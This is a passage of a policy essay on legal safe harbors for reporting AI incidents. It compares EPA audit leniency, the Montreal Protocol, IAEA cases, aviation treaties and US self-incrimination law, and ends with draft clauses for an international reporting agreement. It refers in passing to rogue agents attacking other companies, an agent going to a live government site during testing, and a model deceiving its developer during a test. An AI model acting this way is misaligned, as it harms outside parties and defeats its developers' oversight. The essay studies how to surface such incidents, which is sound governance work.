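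A developer would be unwise to rely on the recommendation, because federal agencies can decline to follow it and it does not bind California's attorney general, the European Commission or a company that wants to sue. "Flexibility" could mean anything from no fine to a longer deadline. An investigation may also outlast the 12 months, and it is unclear from these accounts whether a company that reports in the eleventh month would still be protected in the fourteenth.

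The word "voluntarily" could also limit the leniency. If agencies treat a compulsory report as involuntary, as the Justice Department's old disclosure policy did, the leniency would not cover the serious incidents that infrastructure companies will have to report under CIRCIA.

### Proposals for a safe harbor

Several proposals would give AI developers more reason to report incidents. Of these, the August 2026 draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange offers the least legal protection. It would give companies a place to share what they find without limiting the legal rights of regulators or affected parties, so a regulator could still fine a company over an incident it had shared, and the victim could still sue.

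That keeps the exchange simple, because it requires no change in the law, and victims lose nothing. But joining also does little to protect a company that admits an incident. Companies would probably use such an exchange much as they use the 2015 cybersecurity act, to share technical warnings that don't reveal whose system failed. For example, a developer could tell its competitors that agents tend to look for a live website when a test version fails to load, but it would be less likely to add that its own agent had just done so on a government site and that nobody had yet noticed.

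GovAI goes further and recommends piloting safe harbor arrangements to encourage candid, early reporting. This is one of its seven recommendations, and most of the others would add obligations. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents their models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix what failed and share the lessons. Governments would require more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible for an incident.

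The safe harbor makes more sense as part of that package than alone. Widening the duty to include near misses and internal tests would cover events that a company can easily hide, so the penalty for not reporting would prompt few reports on its own. Specifying what data a company must keep would limit the harm that a safe harbor could do to victims, because a court could still order the company to produce its logs.

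A pilot could also provide the comparison group that researchers studying EPA's Audit Policy lacked. A regulator could protect reports about one type of incident but not another for two years, then check whether the protected reports arrived sooner and contained more information. With so few frontier developers, the results would be suggestive at best. Reports would also need to state when the incident happened and when the company discovered it, so that researchers could distinguish faster reporting from faster detection.

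Another approach, similar to EPA's, is to reward developers for finding incidents by auditing their own systems. AI seems well suited to this because an agent's logs may record what it did months ago, long after an oil film would have dispersed, and a developer can search millions of logs.

A developer may prefer not to search its logs for incidents. Suppose it expects a review of last year's logs to uncover ten incidents, each of which would cost it $2 million if it came to light and has a one in five chance of doing so without the review. Its expected cost is $4 million if it leaves the logs alone and $20 million if it searches them and reports everything. The review therefore adds $16 million to its expected costs, not counting the cost of the review itself.

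Waiving fines can't make up that difference in California, because a developer there owes no fine for failing to report an incident it hasn't discovered. A regulator could penalize developers for not searching, as Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed for companies that don't look for pollution. Or it could protect search findings from use in court, which would reduce the $2 million. If the federal guidance on logs became compulsory, a leniency policy that copied the exclusion for required monitoring in EPA's Audit Policy would disqualify most of what developers find.

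SB 53 could let a federal safe harbor apply in California. The state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict, and a developer can then comply with SB 53 by following that standard. If Michael's process produced a strict enough reporting standard with protections attached, developers might report under it and send California nothing. The state would keep some control because it decides whether to designate the standard.

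### The case for and against shielding developers

The argument for protecting companies that report incidents is that current laws bring in little information. None of the three incidents clearly met California's definition. Reuters noted that companies often disclosed the 2026 incidents involving rogue agents weeks or months afterward, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Legislators could widen the definition, but a broader duty would depend more on companies reporting things that nobody else can see.

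A company that must report without legal protection can also comply while saying very little. Its lawyers will send a short notice, keep engineers from speculating in writing and save the explanation for trial. Companies make a similar argument about the 2015 cybersecurity act. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reported that 35 industry groups were pressing Congress to keep the act's liability safeguards. These groups have an interest in avoiding liability, but they may still be right about what their lawyers will do.

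However, a developer is usually the source of the harm, unlike the hacked companies that CIRCIA protects. Shielding the developer would shift part of the cost of its mistake onto companies such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

US AI policy also relies unusually heavily on lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, and that experts doubt whether existing law covers rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected the policy to lead to disputes over who pays. If lawsuits are the main thing that makes developers careful, immunity from them would weaken that incentive more than it would in an industry with inspectors and permits. Guerrero and Innes found that complete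 immunity was associated with higher toxic emissions, but this is only weak evidence about AI because it comes from routine factory pollution in a few states.

Evidence is also harder for victims of AI incidents to obtain. A neighbor of the tank farm can sample the river and trace the oil to its source. A company attacked by an AI agent can study its own servers, but the developer has the instructions the agent received, the safeguards around it and its record of what it was doing. Sometimes the victim can't tell whose agent it was. Keeping a developer's incident report out of a civil trial could therefore deprive the victim of the only clear account of what happened.

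Developers may not need much protection to report incidents, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many in 2026 without any. Both companies depend on public trust, and outsiders were looking for signs of their agents' activity. When an agent attacks another company, the victim may find it first, so the chance of discovery is high and reporting is often already in the developer's interest. These disclosures are weak evidence of what a smaller developer that few people watch would do, or of whether companies would report incidents that never leave their own networks.

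A shield would be most useful for those internal incidents. If a model deceives its developer during a test and harms nobody outside, no victim loses the right to sue, and hardly anyone else could discover the incident. The public would lose little if the report were protected from regulators and courts, and it might get warnings it would never otherwise receive. The case for protection is much weaker for an attack on another company. At most, a legislature might protect a prompt notice telling the victim what happened and when, while leaving the logs and engineers' emails unprotected and the victim's right to sue intact.

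## How treaty bodies have treated states that report themselves

Under an international agreement on AI incidents, governments would have to report to other governments, sometimes about their own failures. The Clean Water Act's immunity would give them almost no protection, because it keeps a report out of criminal trials and no court can try a state for a crime.

Suppose a government owns the tank farm, and the town downstream is across a border. If the government warns its neighbor, the neighbor may blame it publicly, claim the cost of closing the waterworks and stop buying its fish. The neighbor may also ask to inspect the site, which the government may not want if the tanks supply a naval base. Governments are as tempted to stay silent as the supervisor is. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government told the outside world nothing until the evening of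 April 28, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout.

International law offers three kinds of protection to those who report:

- **Leniency toward the state:** other governments go easier on a state that reports its own breach, as they have under the ozone treaty and in some nuclear cases.
- **A duty to protect private reporters:** each state must shield the people and companies that report to it, as in civil aviation.
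- **A no-admission clause:** the treaty declares that a helpful act, such as giving notice, does not admit liability.

### Reporting a breach of the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as CFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998) allows a case to start when another country complains, the treaty's secretariat spots a problem, or a country reports itself. A country that reports itself must have concluded that it cannot fully comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts", and must explain why in writing.

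Every case goes to a committee of ten countries, which looks for an "amicable solution". The committee can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation, and it must protect what it receives in confidence. It then makes recommendations to a meeting of all the parties. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures* gives the parties three options: assistance, including money and technology; a caution; or suspension of some of the country's treaty rights, such as trading rights.

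The ozone treaty's procedure does not promise better treatment to a country that reports itself than to one accused by another country, and it leaves other parties free to use the treaty's separate process for settling disputes. EPA's Audit Policy is far more specific about what a company gains by reporting itself. Any leniency under the ozone treaty depends on how the parties use their discretion, and Russia's case was an early test of how they would use it.

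### Russia's missed deadline

Russia had to stop using CFCs almost completely by January 1, 1996. In 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in warning that they might miss the deadline. They wanted a five-year grace period, but according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, the committee treated their joint statement as a report of their own non-compliance.

The parties noted that Russia was still in compliance in 1995 but expected it to be in breach the following year. They recommended international aid on the condition that Russia report annually and settle any questions about its reports with the committee. They also allowed Russia to keep exporting the chemicals to other former Soviet states, provided it ensured none were re-exported elsewhere. In 1996 the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25* confirmed the breach and kept the condition on aid.

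In 1998, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* recorded that Russia's CFC consumption had fallen by 41 percent between 1995 and 1996. The parties would treat Russia like a country "in good standing" as long as it kept to its new schedule, and would consider trade measures to cut off the supply of CFCs if it did not.

Russia then missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. It shut down CFC production on December 20, 2000, almost five years after the original deadline. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*, adopted in 2001, noted the missed targets and welcomed the shutdown. It did not impose the trade measures, and it recommended that Russia continue the phase-out with international help.

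Money probably mattered more than the gentle tone. As an industrialized country, Russia could not draw on the treaty's fund for developing countries. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, opened an ozone program in 1995 for countries like Russia, but only if the treaty's parties had endorsed their plans, according to a GEF evaluation. Russia therefore needed the committee's approval to get the money. Because reporting helped Russia get this funding, *r*, the amount a reporter pays in the earlier formula, was negative.

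Paying Russia was reasonable, even though paying a company to report its own spill seemed absurd, because every country benefits from the ozone layer and nobody could force Russia to close its factories. However, a country that expects help has less reason to comply at its own expense. The requirement to make "bona fide efforts" is meant to prevent this, but the committee can't easily check those efforts because it needs an invitation to visit.

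Russia also could not easily have hidden a missed phase-out. The treaty already required annual figures on production and consumption, which would have shown it unless Russia falsified them. The case is therefore good evidence that governments will ask for help with a problem they expect, but much weaker evidence that they would disclose a sudden accident that nobody else had noticed.

Countries still report themselves under this procedure. The Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* shows that in 2025 Israel reported using 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs, against a limit of 1.6 (the treaty weights tonnes by the damage each chemical does to ozone). The committee asked for a plan to return to compliance. Earlier that year it had expressed "serious concern" that North Korea had not explained its 2021 figures, which showed production a hundredth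 of a tonne over the agreed limit. It also reminded North Korea that the parties could cut off its supplies.

North Korea had also exceeded its limits in 2023 and 2024, under a plan that was supposed to bring it back into compliance. That record explains the harsher tone toward it at least as well as a large reward for self-reporting would.

### South Korea's experiments

Nuclear safeguards are a harder test of self-reporting, because governments can hide nuclear work and may face sanctions if others discover it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check. If the agency's board of 35 governments finds a state in "non-compliance", the agency's statute calls for the board to report this to the UN Security Council. The statute does not provide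 for more lenient treatment of states that come forward.

On August 23, 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a government research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. The government said it had learned of the experiments only that June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists had produced about 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to 10 percent on average and up to 77 percent. Weapons designers generally want many kilograms of uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

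This disclosure was at best half voluntary. The IAEA had asked to visit the laser center in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It admitted inspectors in March 2004 but did not let them take samples, and it still maintained that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material. By then the Additional Protocol, a new agreement that required South Korea to make a fuller declaration, had come into force. The August disclosure came with that declaration.

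South Korea had been slower still to admit separating plutonium. Inspectors found traces in samples from a Seoul reactor site in 1997, but South Korea did not acknowledge the work when they raised the matter in 1999. It admitted the work in March 2004, after more samples had confirmed the finding. Its August declaration also left out some of its uranium conversion work, which only inspections revealed. A company that behaved this way would have failed the Audit Policy's condition on independent discovery.

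The board nevertheless treated South Korea gently. Its conclusion, published on November 26 (IAEA, 2004), called the failure to report "of serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. The board welcomed South Korea's cooperation and did not find non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council.

### Libya's announcement and Iran's concealment

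Libya's conduct was much more serious. It had acquired documents on designing and building nuclear weapons and had breached its safeguards agreement over a long period. On December 19, 2003, it announced that it would give up its weapons of mass destruction programs. It then gave inspectors unrestricted access, while the United States and Britain helped dismantle the equipment. Libya had been under pressure too. It had been negotiating secretly with both governments, and two months before the announcement, authorities had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

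On March 10, 2004, the IAEA board found Libya in non-compliance. Its resolution commended Libya for its corrective actions and asked for a report "for information purposes only." Annan (2004) forwarded the resolution to the Security Council in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Praises Libya for Disarmament Efforts* suggested that the board may have wanted to encourage other countries to follow Libya's example.

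An opposition group exposed Iran's hidden program in 2002 by revealing two of its sites. The IAEA's report of November 2003, as quoted by NRDC (2003), an American environmental group, found that Iran's "policy of concealment continued until last month". The IAEA's board still did not find non-compliance that November, after Iran had promised full disclosure and agreed to suspend enrichment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) deplored the breaches and warned that the board would consider "all options" if further serious failures emerged.

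In August 2005 Iran resumed uranium conversion, a step before enrichment. On September 24 the IAEA board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. According to the text in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005), the finding rested on the breaches detailed in the November 2003 report, so the board had known about them for almost two years when it voted.

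The board still did not report Iran to the Security Council immediately. According to the *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006), members held off in September and again in November 2005 to give Iran another chance. They voted to report it on February 4, 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that December.

| State and date | How the activities came to light | Board's finding | Consequence |
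|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, November 2003 | Opposition group and inspectors | Breaches deplored, but no finding of non-compliance | Warning |
| Libya, March 2004 | Libya's announcement, under pressure | Non-compliance | Security Council told for information only |
| South Korea, November 2004 | Inspectors' samples and South Korea's declarations | "Serious concern", but no finding of non-compliance | Continued inspections |
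| Iran, September 2005 to February 2006 | Mostly known since 2003 | Non-compliance | Report to the Security Council, then sanctions |

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance again in June 2025, this time for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites (IAEA, 2025). In 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

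### Did alliances decide the outcome?

Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) compared South Korea's and Iran's experiments to argue that the IAEA favored South Korea, a US ally. South Korea had used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium in its undeclared enrichment work, and Iran had used 8 kilograms in experiments of the same kind. The comparison is fair for the experiments, but Iran was also building a large enrichment plant, while South Korea had dismantled its equipment.

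Politics influenced some votes. Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat* reported that observers attributed India's 2005 vote against Iran to its new relationship with the United States. According to leaked accounts of the vote, South Korea also voted against Iran, ten months after the board had spared South Korea itself.

But alliances do not explain every case. Libya received lenient treatment even though it was still under US sanctions when it came forward. Iran was on bad terms with Washington in both 2003 and 2005, yet the board treated the same past breaches differently. The main change was in Iran's conduct. It had resumed conversion work, and inspectors still could not resolve important questions.

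Alliances may better explain why South Korea avoided a finding of non-compliance, even though it had obstructed inspectors for longer than Libya did after its announcement. Another possible reason is that Libya's program was much more serious. Three countries are too few to tell which reason mattered more.

A government considering disclosure could reasonably conclude that stopping the activity and opening its sites would improve its chances of lenient treatment. But it could not know the outcome in advance, because the board votes after seeing the evidence. This uncertainty is worse than what a company faces under the Audit Policy, because some of the governments voting may be rivals.

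The board also could not promise how other governments would act later. In 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea cited his disarmament as a mistake it would not repeat. But Libya had given up a secret weapons program as well as disclosing it, so its fate is a poor guide to the risks of reporting an accident.

South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the scientists who ran the laser experiments in 2000 had acted without the government's knowledge. If so, only about 14 scientists and the head of their institute could have reported the experiments at the time. The agency's board was lenient toward the state, but that leniency did not protect any of them.

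### What aviation treaties require states to protect

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944. A state where an aircraft crashes must promptly notify the other states most concerned, including those where the aircraft was registered and built. The purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". The investigating state must not allow cockpit recordings, witness statements and certain other records to be used for purposes other than accident investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to investigations.

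Annex 19, which covers safety reports more generally, requires states to protect information from voluntary reporting systems against use in disciplinary, civil, administrative and criminal proceedings. It makes exceptions for gross negligence, willful misconduct and crime, and for cases in which the needs of justice outweigh the harm to safety reporting. For compulsory reports, it only recommends this protection. Spill notices are compulsory, so an equivalent rule for spills would only recommend protecting them. The EU's aviation regulation protects compulsory reports as well.

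An airline that flies to forty countries can therefore expect some protection in all of them, which no single government could promise. But each state writes its own law and decides when the exceptions apply, and ICAO can't overrule a national judge who releases a recording. A state that doesn't follow a standard can also notify ICAO of the difference instead of changing its law.

These rules, which protect people and companies from the state, don't protect the state from other governments. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it. Four countries that had lost citizens or residents later sued Iran at the International Court of Justice. Annex 13 did not prevent the suit, nor had it made the Iranian government candid during those three days, when the evidence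 pointed to its own armed forces.

### Acting without admitting liability

The Montreal Convention of 1999, a treaty on compensation for airline passengers that is unrelated to the ozone treaty, addresses a similar fear. National law may require an airline to make early payments to families after a fatal crash, and the airline might worry that paying would look like accepting blame. Article 28 therefore provides that such payments "shall not constitute a recognition of liability". The families get money quickly and can still sue for the rest.

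That clause covers payments, whereas the EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 applies a similar idea to reports of cybersecurity incidents. It provides that the mere act of notification "shall not subject the notifying entity to increased liability". The directive is EU legislation, not a treaty clause, but member states must write it into their national laws.

Governments have also protected themselves with language of this kind. When they adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, they agreed in an accompanying decision that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for "any liability or compensation". This goes further than a no-admission clause because it rules out claims based on the article, whoever was at fault.

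If a no-admission clause applied to the tank farm on the border, the downstream country could not argue that the warning itself was an admission of blame. It could still quote what the warning said about the open valve, take its own samples and claim its costs. The clause would therefore do little about compensation, and nothing about sanctions or the naval base's secrets. It would mainly help in the first hours, when a lawyer might otherwise delay a warning to argue over its wording. Because the downstream country would give up almost nothing, governments might agree to the clause more readily than to a rule that kept the warning out of evidence.

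## Whether an international AI incident agreement could include a safe harbor

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly how the recipient of a warning may use it, so a government that sends one has no promise of protection.

### The US-China channel

The two governments announced the channel in nearly the same words, but the White House referred to "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", while China's State Council referred to "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The arrangement has no enforcement or verification mechanism, so *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that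 makes rivals more transparent to each other.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left unclear who would staff the channel, which incidents would count and what either side should do after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

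The channel's main purpose seems to be preventing an accidental war. American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). To calm such a crisis, a message has to include an admission, such as that a company has lost control of its agent. That admission reassures the other government because it means nobody ordered an attack, but it would also be the most useful statement for a victim's lawyer to quote.

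Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, examines the usual model for the channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create these centers in 1987, and the centers pass notices about arms control around the clock. Each government reports on weapons it owns. Private companies run the leading AI systems, however, and a government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. Some of the recent hacking incidents came to light only because the companies reported themselves.

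### Common definitions and thresholds

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published a common framework for AI incident reporting, which Sidhu and colleagues describe as a would-be global benchmark. The framework uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition excludes near misses because it requires actual harm. The framework gives countries a shared vocabulary but imposes no duty to report, and China is not an OECD member.

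Many countries also lack established domestic systems that could supply reports under an international agreement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Two proposals suggest which incidents one country should report to another. The undated policy memo *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* sets low thresholds: death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. Governments would have 48 hours from the incident to send a short summary through existing national contact points. Counting from the incident is a mistake, because a developer that finds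 a break-in three months later has already missed the deadline. The memo also says the system would probably work best if reports are voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. That amounts to a safe harbor, but the memo doesn't explain what would stop a government from punishing someone.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for sorting incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that need only shared information ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard"). Three events trigger escalation even before any harm is known: a model helps someone toward a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or the developer loses control of the model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report smallpox no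 matter how few people are ill. Other criteria group small incidents that share a cause, or depend on whether the damage crosses borders or is irreversible.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. One of the alerts was a case of "strategic misalignment by autonomous agent", so people can still disagree about what losing control means, even with a list of automatic triggers. Still, triggers that don't depend on harm are a better starting point for early warning than a count of the injured, as the Medicare breach suggests.

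### The argument for a safe harbor

The memo supplies part of an argument for protecting those who report. A fuller reconstruction has four premises:

1. Fear of the consequences makes companies and governments report late.
2. They would believe a promise of protection.
3. The protection would gain more in early warning than it lost in deterrence.
4. It would hold in every country likely to act on the report.

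The argument depends on all four. A promise has no effect if nobody believes it, and if it binds only the country that makes it, the victims' government is still free to act and has the strongest reason to do so.

### Whether fear causes the delay

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that information sharing quickly loses value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would all benefit from less liability, but their behavior fits the claim. In 2025 they agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, all of which a company can share without admitting that its own model has hurt anyone. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security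 purposes.

Studies of EPA's Audit Policy also support a safe harbor, though leniency there mostly brought in reports of paperwork violations. The AI incidents of 2026 provide weaker support. Most of the delay in the false homicide tip case came before Anthropic noticed anything, so a safe harbor would have made little difference.

An international warning can also be delayed by either the company or its government. Suppose a company promptly tells its own government about 80 percent of serious incidents, and the government promptly tells the affected country about half of those (all figures invented). The affected country then gets a prompt warning for 40 percent of serious incidents. Raising the company's share to 90 percent would increase that to only 45 percent, while raising the government's share to 75 percent instead would increase it to 60 percent. A safe harbor designed only for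 companies could therefore miss the larger problem of governments not passing warnings on promptly.

Governments may avoid reporting AI incidents for reasons that no legal rule removes, such as embarrassment and the wish to hide what a system can do. Fear of legal consequences probably also causes some delay in reporting, mostly for incidents that outsiders would never discover, but nobody has measured the effect.

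### Whether anyone would believe the promise

In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The law firm summary *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (K&L Gates, 2026) cautioned that protections for companies sharing information might be temporary, because the core ones come from the 2015 information-sharing act, which Congress has extended only for short periods. A company admitting a serious failure will want protection that outlasts the resulting investigation. An agreement could provide this by protecting each notice permanently from the moment the company sends it, even if a country later withdraws.

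A government has some reason to trust a rival's promise not to use incident notices in court, but very little reason to trust a promise not to use them for intelligence. A defendant would see a notice offered as evidence and could object, whereas nobody outside an intelligence agency would find out if it read the notice to learn how another country's models fail.

The practical answer is to limit the notice to what recipients need in order to respond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes quotes on the channel, thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. For example, a notice could tell a hospital which accounts to lock without explaining how the developer trained the model.

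Trust may also grow with use, as it probably did in NASA's reporting system for pilots. But pilots file reports often and can hear from colleagues whether the promise was kept. Two governments might exchange only one serious notice a year, and a single breach could end the arrangement.

### What early warning gains and deterrence loses

A safe harbor can reduce total harm even if it makes developers somewhat less careful. Let *q* be the share of incidents that developers report promptly and *h* the share of the harm that a prompt report prevents. The average incident then does 1 − *qh* of the harm it would do unreported. If a safe harbor raises *q* from *q*₀ to *q*₁, it reduces total harm as long as the number of incidents grows by less than

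(1 − *q*₀*h*) / (1 − *q*₁*h*) − 1.

The inputs below are invented.

| Kind of incident | Prompt reporting without and with a safe harbor | Harm a prompt report prevents | Largest tolerable rise in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, and still spreading | 40% to 70% | 50% | 23% |
| Hidden, but the damage is over | 40% to 70% | 10% | 3% |
| Victims notice quickly anyway | 85% to 90% | 50% | 5% |

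Guerrero and Innes estimated an 11.7 percent increase in factory emissions under complete immunity. An increase that large would be acceptable only in the first row. The premise is therefore plausible for incidents that are hidden and still doing damage, but doubtful for most others.

The table doesn't show the tradeoff between encouraging reports and preserving deterrence. A rule that protects only the notice barely weakens deterrence, because regulators can still use the developer's logs, but this also means it gives a company little extra reason to report. Immunity alone would change a company's decision only if it covered lawsuits or large fines, and the threat of those makes the company careful. A penalty for failing to report avoids this problem, as the earlier reporting formula showed, so any sensible agreement would rely on it more than on immunity.

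### Compelled statements and other countries' courts

American law on compelled statements shows how much a treaty would have to add. In *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964), which *Kastigar* drew on, a port agency questioned witnesses about a work stoppage at the Hoboken piers. They had immunity from New York and New Jersey but still feared federal charges. The Supreme Court held that a state may compel such testimony only if federal prosecutors cannot use it or anything derived from it. The Court imposed that restriction itself, though the federal government had never agreed to it.

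*United States v. Balsys* (1998) shows the limit of that approach. The Justice Department wanted Aloyzas Balsys, a Lithuanian immigrant in New York, to say what he had done during the Second World War because it suspected him of taking part in Nazi persecution, which could have led to his deportation. Balsys refused because he feared prosecution in Lithuania and Israel. By seven votes to two, the Supreme Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination does not cover fear of prosecution by a foreign government, which, unlike the federal prosecutors in *Murphy*, is not bound by the Constitution.

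The Court in *Balsys* suggested, without deciding, that a witness might have a valid Fifth Amendment claim if the United States and its allies adopted similar criminal laws against an international offense and the United States granted immunity at home to collect evidence for the others to use. An AI treaty that created shared offenses and circulated compelled reports to foreign prosecutors could come close to this. A clause forbidding those prosecutors to use the reports would remove most of the problem.

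In *United States v. Allen* (2017), the Second Circuit held that the Fifth Amendment keeps compelled testimony out of American criminal trials even when a foreign government compelled it. Britain's financial regulator had required two former Rabobank employees, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to answer questions about rigging a benchmark interest rate. They could have gone to prison for refusing. The regulator later gave transcripts of their answers to a former colleague, Paul Robson, who read them closely and then became a witness for American prosecutors. A jury convicted both men, but the court threw out the convictions and dismissed the charges because prosecutors could not prove that Robson's evidence was not derived from the transcripts.

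An engineer whom British law forces to describe an incident can therefore keep that statement out of a criminal trial in New York, but the US Constitution would not keep a statement forced by American law out of a trial in London. *Allen* also protects only individuals, in criminal cases, where the privilege against self-incrimination applies. The privilege may not cover a notice that gives only the time and place of an incident.

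A treaty would have to supply the rest:

- **Domestic force.** Each country would need a law that binds its own courts, regulators and local prosecutors. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations cannot bind American courts until Congress legislates.
- **Companies and fines.** The privilege covers neither, so the treaty must name them.
- **Claims between governments.** No domestic privilege protects a state from another state.
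- **Onward sharing.** A country that receives a notice should be able to pass it only to those that accept the same limits. Treaties on criminal evidence often contain a similar restriction.

Even then, countries that don't join could use any notice that reached them against the reporter. Members of an agreement can protect reporters across their borders, but each member has to pass legislation to do so.

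### A possible set of clauses

The design below is an illustration, not a government's proposal. It borrows most of its parts, and the last column marks what is invented.

| Clause | Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer loses control of a model, someone steals its weights, it helps someone toward a mass-casualty weapon, or it disrupts critical infrastructure abroad for over an hour | Gomez and colleagues for the triggers that need no harm; the bilateral memo for the one-hour test |
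| Deadline | The developer notifies its own government and the affected country within 24 hours of discovery, or at once if lives are at risk; its government adds a notice within another 24 | The 48-hour total follows the bilateral memo; the split and the direct foreign notice are invented |
| Minimum content | What failed, which systems it reached, whether it is contained, how to stop it, when it began and when the developer found it | Mostly the bilateral memo; the two dates and instructions for stopping it are additions |
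| Who is protected | The people who prepare or send the notice, the developer and the reporting government; employers may not retaliate | Spill law, CIRCIA and EU aviation law; protecting the government is an addition |
| No use of the notice | No member's courts or regulators may use the notice as evidence, and no member may cite it in a claim against another; in criminal cases against individuals, derived evidence is also barred | CIRCIA and Superfund; the extension to every member is invented |
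| Smaller fine | A developer that reports on time pays half the ordinary fine for the incident | EPA's Audit Policy; the half is invented |
| Exclusions | No protection for intentional harm or knowingly false notices | EU aviation law and the Clean Water Act |
| Victims' claims | Victims can sue, use the notice to learn whom to sue, and obtain the developer's logs | CIRCIA leaves ordinary records open to victims; access across borders is invented |
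| Penalty for silence | Up to 3 percent of a company's turnover, with smaller, rising penalties for lateness; a government that conceals an incident loses its own protection | The EU AI Act for the maximum; the rest is invented |

The forum of AI companies warns that reports due on tight deadlines are unreliable if developers are expected to have already found the root cause, so the 24-hour notice doesn't require one. The bilateral memo would also include a model card, a document describing the model, but the design omits it because the hospital doesn't need it and a rival might find it useful.

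*Allen* explains the different treatment of people and companies. A warning has to circulate widely, and everyone who reads it may become a witness. If companies also had protection against derived evidence, a regulator might have to prove that each witness had learned nothing from the notice, and few cases would survive. Companies therefore get protection only for the notice itself. Individual engineers get the wider protection because prison is a stronger reason to keep quiet, but careless ones would often escape prosecution. A prosecutor would need evidence of intent that didn't come from the notice before relying on the exclusion for intentional harm.

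A developer might delay reporting an incident until it is about to be caught. The reporting deadline runs from discovery, so investigators would see the delay in the logs and the developer would owe the penalty for lateness. Protection also ends once a victim or an authority has contacted the developer about the incident. Developers know whether anyone has contacted them, so this cutoff is easier to apply than a test of whether someone would have discovered the incident anyway, the question that kept Captain Hazelwood in court for years.

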